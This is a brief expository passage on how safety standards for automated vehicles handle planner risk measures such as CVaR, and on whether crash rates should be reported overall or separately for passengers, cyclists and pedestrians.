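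The summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a safety management system, several kinds of testing, a documented safety case and monitoring after deployment. It does not mention expected cost, CVaR or any other aggregate. A standard of this kind can leave the planner's design to the manufacturer. One company might meet it with a risk-neutral planner that assigns a very high cost to collisions, and another with a planner that uses CVaR.

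Regulators who compare automated cars with human drivers still have to choose how to aggregate crash rates. An overall rate averages across everyone on the road, so a fleet could pass by protecting its passengers very well while putting cyclists in more danger than human drivers do. Separate rates for passengers, cyclists and pedestrians would reveal this. Regulators also have to decide how much safer than human drivers automated cars must be. Geisslinger and colleagues expect the public to demand significantly more safety from automated cars than from human drivers.
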